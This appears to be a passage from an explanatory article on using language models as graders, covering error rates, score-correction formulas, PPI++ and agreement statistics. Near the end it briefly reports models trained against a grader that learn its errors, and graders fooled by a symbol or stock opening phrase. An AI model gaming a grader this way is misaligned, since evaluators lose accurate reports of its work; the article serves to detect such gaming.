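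Badshah and Sajjad (2024), in *Reference-Guided Verdict*, found a difference in the other direction, against the larger model, though it amounted to only a few answers. On 100 of the benchmark's questions, they compared the majority verdict of three people with that of three language models given a reference answer. Mistral 7B scored 60% with the human graders and 58% with the model graders, while Llama 3.1 70B scored 55% with the human graders and 48% with the model graders.

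The choice of grader can change scores much more than this. Sun had three graders score the same set of answers from Llama 3 8B. Llama 3.3 70B gave them 59% with its default prompt and 83% with a more detailed one, and a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters gave them 70%. Without human labels for these answers, we can't tell which score is most accurate.

### TruthfulJudge

Training on human labels can still produce a much better grader than a general-purpose model. In *When Slower Isn't Truer*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2025) built TruthfulJudge to compare pairs of answers to questions about misleading images. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 7,100 human-labelled comparisons, with written critiques from GPT-4o. The trained model agreed with people on 88.4% of 812 test pairs, up from 54.2% before training. Four larger or commercial models scored between 52% and 64%,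 but none had been trained on this kind of comparison.

According to the paper's text, these rival graders accepted nearly a third of false answers, but its results show higher rates of 36% to 52%, compared with 12% for TruthfulJudge. For four of the five graders, this rate is one minus their accuracy, as one would expect if a grader has to pick one of two answers. The rate does not show how often they would accept a false answer presented alone.

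Fang and colleagues also compared how often graders preferred one model's answers to another's. People chose GPT-4o's answer over Qwen2.5-VL-72B's 51.4% of the time, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did so only 40.4% of the time, clearly favoring Qwen. TruthfulJudge put GPT-4o ahead by 0.6 points.

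## Measuring a grader's errors and correcting the scores

If a grader's TPR and FPR for a model are known, its graded score can be converted back into true accuracy. Solving the score identity for p gives

p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

The formula comes from disease screening. A screening test misses some people who are ill and flags some who are not, so the share who test positive is a poor estimate of the share who have the disease. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to rapid HIV tests of 225 pregnant people in East Africa, 5.3% of whom tested positive. The test detects 94.1% of infections and wrongly flags 3.1% of uninfected people, so the corrected figure is (0.053 − 0.031)/(0.941 − 0.031),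 or 2.4%. Its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, mostly because the study that measured the test's errors included only 32 uninfected people.

### Separate and pooled error rates

Take the earlier example of two models that are each right half the time, with a TPR of 95% for both and the FPRs that Zhou and colleagues measured, 32% for the weaker model and 83% for the stronger one. Their graded scores are 63.5% and 89%. With each model's own error rates, the formula recovers the true accuracy of both:

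weaker model: (0.635 − 0.32) / (0.95 − 0.32) = 50%

stronger model: (0.89 − 0.83) / (0.95 − 0.83) = 50%.

An evaluator who wants to save labelling might combine the two models' wrong answers and use the average FPR, 57.5%, for both:

weaker model: (0.635 − 0.575) / (0.95 − 0.575) = 16%

stronger model: (0.89 − 0.575) / (0.95 − 0.575) = 84%.

A pooled correction makes the comparison much worse, increasing the stronger model's false lead from 25.5 points to 68. It assumes that the grader has the same error rates on both models' answers, so it treats the whole gap between their scores as a real difference in accuracy and enlarges it by dividing by 0.375.

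This also happens with real data. Fiedler applied the correction to Mistral Large's scores for Gemma and Qwen. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Subject | True lead | Lead in graded scores | Corrected with shared error rates | Corrected with separate error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
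| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |

Correcting the scores with shared error rates made both comparisons worse, and the resulting intervals exclude the true value. Correcting them with separate rates gave intervals that include it, but the interval for biology is too wide to be useful.

Fiedler suggests calculating TPR − FPR for each model and not sharing error rates if the two results clearly differ. Sharing can still be a mistake when they don't. In mathematics, the difference was small enough to be due to chance, but the shared correction still roughly doubled the error. The check also fails to detect leniency toward one model that raises its TPR and FPR by the same amount. If TPR and FPR are 80% and 30% for one model and 95% and 45% for another, TPR − FPR is 50 points for both. If the second model's true accuracy is 50%, the formula would put it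 at 80% when used with the first model's rates.

How often a grader's error rates differ between models depends on the models and the task. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) compared pairs of AI agents under various graders and found a statistically significant effect of unequal error rates in 10 of 90 comparisons. In comparisons of a Claude agent with a Llama agent, five graders showed this effect, which widened the gap between the agents by 7.5 to 12.2 points. Using error rates measured on one agent to correct another's scores failed because the rates differed, not just because the correction added noise.

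### How many answers to label by hand

The correction also magnifies errors in the graded score. On a test of about 435 answers, the stronger model's graded score has a standard error of 1.5 points. The correction divides by 0.12 for this model, so an error of that size becomes a 12.5-point error in the estimated accuracy. For the weaker model, a 1.5-point error becomes only 2.4 points.

Having the grader mark more answers reduces this error with little effort, but someone still has to measure TPR and FPR by hand. For the stronger model, overestimating FPR by one point lowers the corrected accuracy by about 4 points. If this model scored 82%, the formula would give an impossible accuracy of −8%. Edwards and colleagues treat such values as a sign that the assumed error rates may not apply to the group being measured.

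Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty. If the grader has marked a practically unlimited number of answers, the variance of the corrected accuracy is about

[(1 − p)² × FPR × (1 − FPR) / m₀ + p² × TPR × (1 − TPR) / m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²,

where m₀ is the number of wrong answers labelled by hand and m₁ the number of right ones. To get a 95% interval of plus or minus 5 points, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, an evaluator would need about 510 labels for the weaker model and 10,000 for the stronger one.

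Labelling a random sample of 385 answers without a grader would give the same precision, so in this example the correction takes more work than ignoring the grader. Under Lee and colleagues' formula, a grader that is equally good at accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones must do each more than about 85% of the time to save any labelling. None of the seven graders they tested on human preferences from Chatbot Arena was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on the benchmark AlpacaEval.

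### Constrained maximum likelihood

The correction formula needs so many labels because it uses them only to estimate the grader's error rates. If the labelled answers are a random sample of the model's output, the share that are right is also an estimate of the model's true accuracy. Newer methods use both the error rates and this direct estimate.

Shen and colleagues do this with constrained maximum likelihood. People label a small random sample of one model's answers, and the grader marks both that sample and a much larger set. Each hand-labelled answer falls into one of four groups. (Shen and colleagues estimate failures, so the probabilities are rewritten here for correct answers.)

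| Hand label | Grader accepts | Grader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Right | p × TPR | p × (1 − TPR) |
| Wrong | (1 − p) × FPR | (1 − p) × (1 − FPR) |

When only the grader has marked an answer, it accepts the answer with probability q, given by the score identity, and rejects it with probability 1 − q. Multiplying the probabilities for all the answers gives the likelihood of the data for any choice of p, TPR and FPR. Ordinary maximum likelihood picks the three values that maximize this likelihood.

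With few hand labels, the best-fitting error rates can be implausible, so Shen and colleagues limit them. They use the hand-labelled sample to calculate a 75% credible interval for each rate, a range that should contain the true rate with 75% probability. Suppose the grader accepts 95 of the 100 right answers in the sample and 83 of the 100 wrong ones. TPR must then lie between about 91% and 97%, and FPR between about 78% and 87%. A computer starts from the values in the sample and adjusts all three in small steps to raise the likelihood. If a step takes TPR or FPR outside its range, the computer moves that rate back to the nearest limit.

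The limits make the estimate steadier but can bias it, since a 75% interval will miss the true rate about a quarter of the time. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe replies, neither of which measured truthfulness, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods that have no limits. A second version sorts answers into groups by the grader's confidence, estimates each group separately and combines the results. It reduced the error by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when there were few labels.

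The method assumes that every answer comes from the same model. Running it separately for each model avoids assuming that the grader's error rates are the same for all of them. Using limits from another model would bring back the bias from pooled error rates, and collecting more verdicts from the grader would not remove it.

### Prediction-powered inference

A simpler method, PPI++, starts with the accuracy of the hand-labelled sample and uses the grader to adjust for an unusually easy or hard sample. PPI stands for prediction-powered inference. The estimate is

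accuracy of the sample + λ × (graded score on the large set − graded score on the sample).

Suppose people find that 54% of the stronger model's sampled answers are right. The grader accepts 92% of the sample but only 89% of the large set, which suggests that the sample was slightly too favourable. We therefore subtract the 3-point difference, multiplied by a weight λ (lambda), from the 54%. The weight depends on how informative the grader is. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the value that minimises the estimate's variance. With the error rates in this example, it is about 0.31 for the stronger model and 0.68 for the weaker one. The estimate for the stronger model is then 54 − 0.31 × 3, or about 53%.

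The table shows how many hand labels each method needs for a 95% interval of plus or minus 5 points, assuming 50% true accuracy and unlimited verdicts from the grader.

| Method | Weaker model (FPR 32%) | Stronger model (FPR 83%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand labels only | 385 | 385 |
| Correction formula | 510 | 10,000 |
| PPI++ or maximum likelihood without limits | 220 | 370 |

PPI++ never divides by a small number. If the grader is uninformative, λ is close to zero and the estimate is just the accuracy of the hand-labelled sample. But the grader then saves little labelling, reducing the number of labels needed for the stronger model by only 4%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a theorem by Dorner and colleagues showing that no such method can save more than half the labels if the grader is no more capable than the model it grades.

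PPI++ works whatever the grader's error rates are for each model, but people must label a random sample of each model's own answers. If they label mainly easy questions, the estimate will be too high. Lee and colleagues note that the correction formula still works when the labelled set has a different share of right answers from the set being scored, as long as the grader's TPR and FPR are the same on both. Evaluators might therefore reuse one labelled set for many models, but this is risky when those rates vary between models.

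In Fiedler's mathematics comparison, PPI++ put Gemma 0.9 points behind Qwen, close to the true lead of 0.3. In biology it got the direction right but estimated a lead of 14.9 points instead of 4.8, and its interval excluded the true value.

### Agreement and accuracy

Many evaluators skip these measurements and report only how often a grader agrees with people. But a very poor grader can still have a high agreement rate. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time and a grader accepts 95% of its right answers and 83% of its wrong ones, the grader agrees with correct hand labels on 87% of answers, even though it misses most of the model's mistakes. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance, is only 0.14.

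Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language models as graders on three benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 verdicts. On MT-Bench, the graders agreed with people's choice of the better of two replies 79% to 85% of the time, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third. But with that much chance agreement, 85% would give a kappa of 0.78, so chance explains only part of the gap. Another likely reason is that the percentages leave out pairs that people called a tie, while kappa may include them.

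A grader can match people's preferences well and still be bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. Llama 3.3 70B agreed with people on 84% of the MT-Bench pairs and had the fifth-highest kappa of the 21 graders. On JudgeBench, where the labels reflect objective correctness, it agreed with the labels only 66% of the time and ranked 20th. Claude Opus 4.6 had almost the same agreement on MT-Bench, 85%, but reached 96% on JudgeBench.

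A grader's agreement with itself is even weaker evidence of accuracy, because a grader can make the same mistakes consistently, as Qwen 3 8B did. Its test-retest reliability was 0.992 when it judged the same MT-Bench pairs repeatedly. But when Norman and colleagues showed it every pair in both orders, the share of verdicts for one position was 19 points away from an even split. Its kappa on JudgeBench was 0.29.

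Norman and colleagues recommend reporting kappa, swapping the order of answers, repeating the test and using at least two benchmarks. These steps would expose many bad graders, but none measures whether the grader is more lenient with one model than another.

### Common remedies

**A stronger grader** can catch mistakes that a weaker one misses. On JudgeBench, kappa was 0.31 for GPT-4o, 0.61 for GPT-5.4 and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. But the advantage shrinks if the graded models improve too, and a larger grader can still make simple mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a test that gave graders a single symbol or a stock opening phrase in place of an answer. Llama 3 70B accepted these 81% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 67%, GPT-4o 15% and OpenAI's o1 6%.

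**Reference answers** make a grader rely less on its own knowledge, but they can lower TPR as well as FPR. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, rule-based checkers accepted 86% to 93% of correct mathematics answers but only 35% to 58% of correct general science answers. A model whose wording differs more from the references will lose more points, so an evaluator still has to measure TPR for each model.

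**A panel of graders** helps when its members make different mistakes. Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. The graders' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the effective number of independent votes was

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

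With that correlation, even an unlimited number of graders would amount to only about 2.6 independent votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On a second dataset, the panel did 6.5 points worse than its best member. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time. Kohli chose many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible answers. Hossain and colleagues found a similar loss in other tasks, where ten open models amounted to about 3.5 independent graders. Using different model families, prompts or training seeds did not eliminate the shared errors.

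Independence alone would not fix the example with two equally accurate models, because voting helps only on answers that most of the graders judge correctly. Suppose nine graders with fully independent errors each accept 95% of right answers. If each accepts 32% of the weaker model's wrong answers, a majority accepts only 13%. But if each accepts 83% of the stronger model's wrong answers, a majority accepts 99%. The models' scores would be about 56% and 99.5%, a wider gap than with one grader.

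**Blinding for style** means hiding the models' names, rewriting all answers in a common style and showing pairs in both orders. It can reduce leniency that comes from reputation or polished writing, but rewriting cannot remove a coherent mistake in the content. In one experiment cited by Gupta and Joshi, researchers trained a model against a grader that scores reasoning steps, then rephrased the model's responses. This removed 43% of the gain in reward, so much of the apparent improvement had depended on wording. Length seems to matter less than it used to. In Norman and colleagues' study, the difference in length between two answers had almost no correlation with the verdict for any of the 21 graders, though the study used only one prompt for comparing pairs.

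**A second grader never used in training** can reveal whether a model has learned the first grader's errors, as the clean grader did in the fruit experiment. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the reward from a language-model checker began to diverge from true correctness around step 450 of training, which the reward alone would not reveal. The second grader has to make different mistakes from the first, or it will approve the same wrong answers. Han recommends using a different model family and a different source of evidence, such as tools or outside information. The second grader becomes less useful if developers repeatedly choose the model version it scores highest, because this also optimises against a grader.

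### What an evaluation report should state

A report that compares models should give the grader's TPR and FPR for each model, measured on that model's own outputs. It should also state how many answers people labelled, how those answers were chosen, and the uncertainty in each rate. Fiedler recommends stating whether the scores are raw or corrected, naming the correction method, and making a weaker claim if the grader is poor or its error rates differ between models. After a developer updates a model, the grader's old error rates for that model may no longer apply.

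The rates should also be broken down by question type, because an average can hide a blind spot completely. In the idealised fruit example, the model with strong targeting had a TPR and FPR of 95% each. TPR − FPR is then zero, so the correction formula cannot give an answer. Separate rates for each topic solve the problem. On ordinary questions, TPR is 100% and FPR is 0%, so a score of 95% means 95% accuracy. On fruit questions the rates are reversed, and the same score gives

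(0.95 − 1) / (0 − 1) = 5%.

Averaging the scores for the two topics gives the true accuracy of 50%. But an evaluator has to think of the relevant topic first, and dividing the labels among more topics makes each estimate less precise.

Hand checks of accepted answers are a cheap way to find out whether a high score hides many mistakes. In the example with two equally accurate models, about 25 of every 100 accepted answers from the weaker model would be wrong, compared with about 47 from the stronger one. Checking 100 from each would usually be enough to reveal the difference. To estimate true accuracy, people must also check some rejected answers:

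p = q × (share of accepted answers that are right) + (1 − q) × (share of rejected answers that are right).

For the stronger model, this is 0.89 × 0.534 + 0.11 × 0.227, or 50%. The people checking need enough time, expertise and access to sources to find the mistakes themselves. They should not see the grader's verdict, because it could influence their own.
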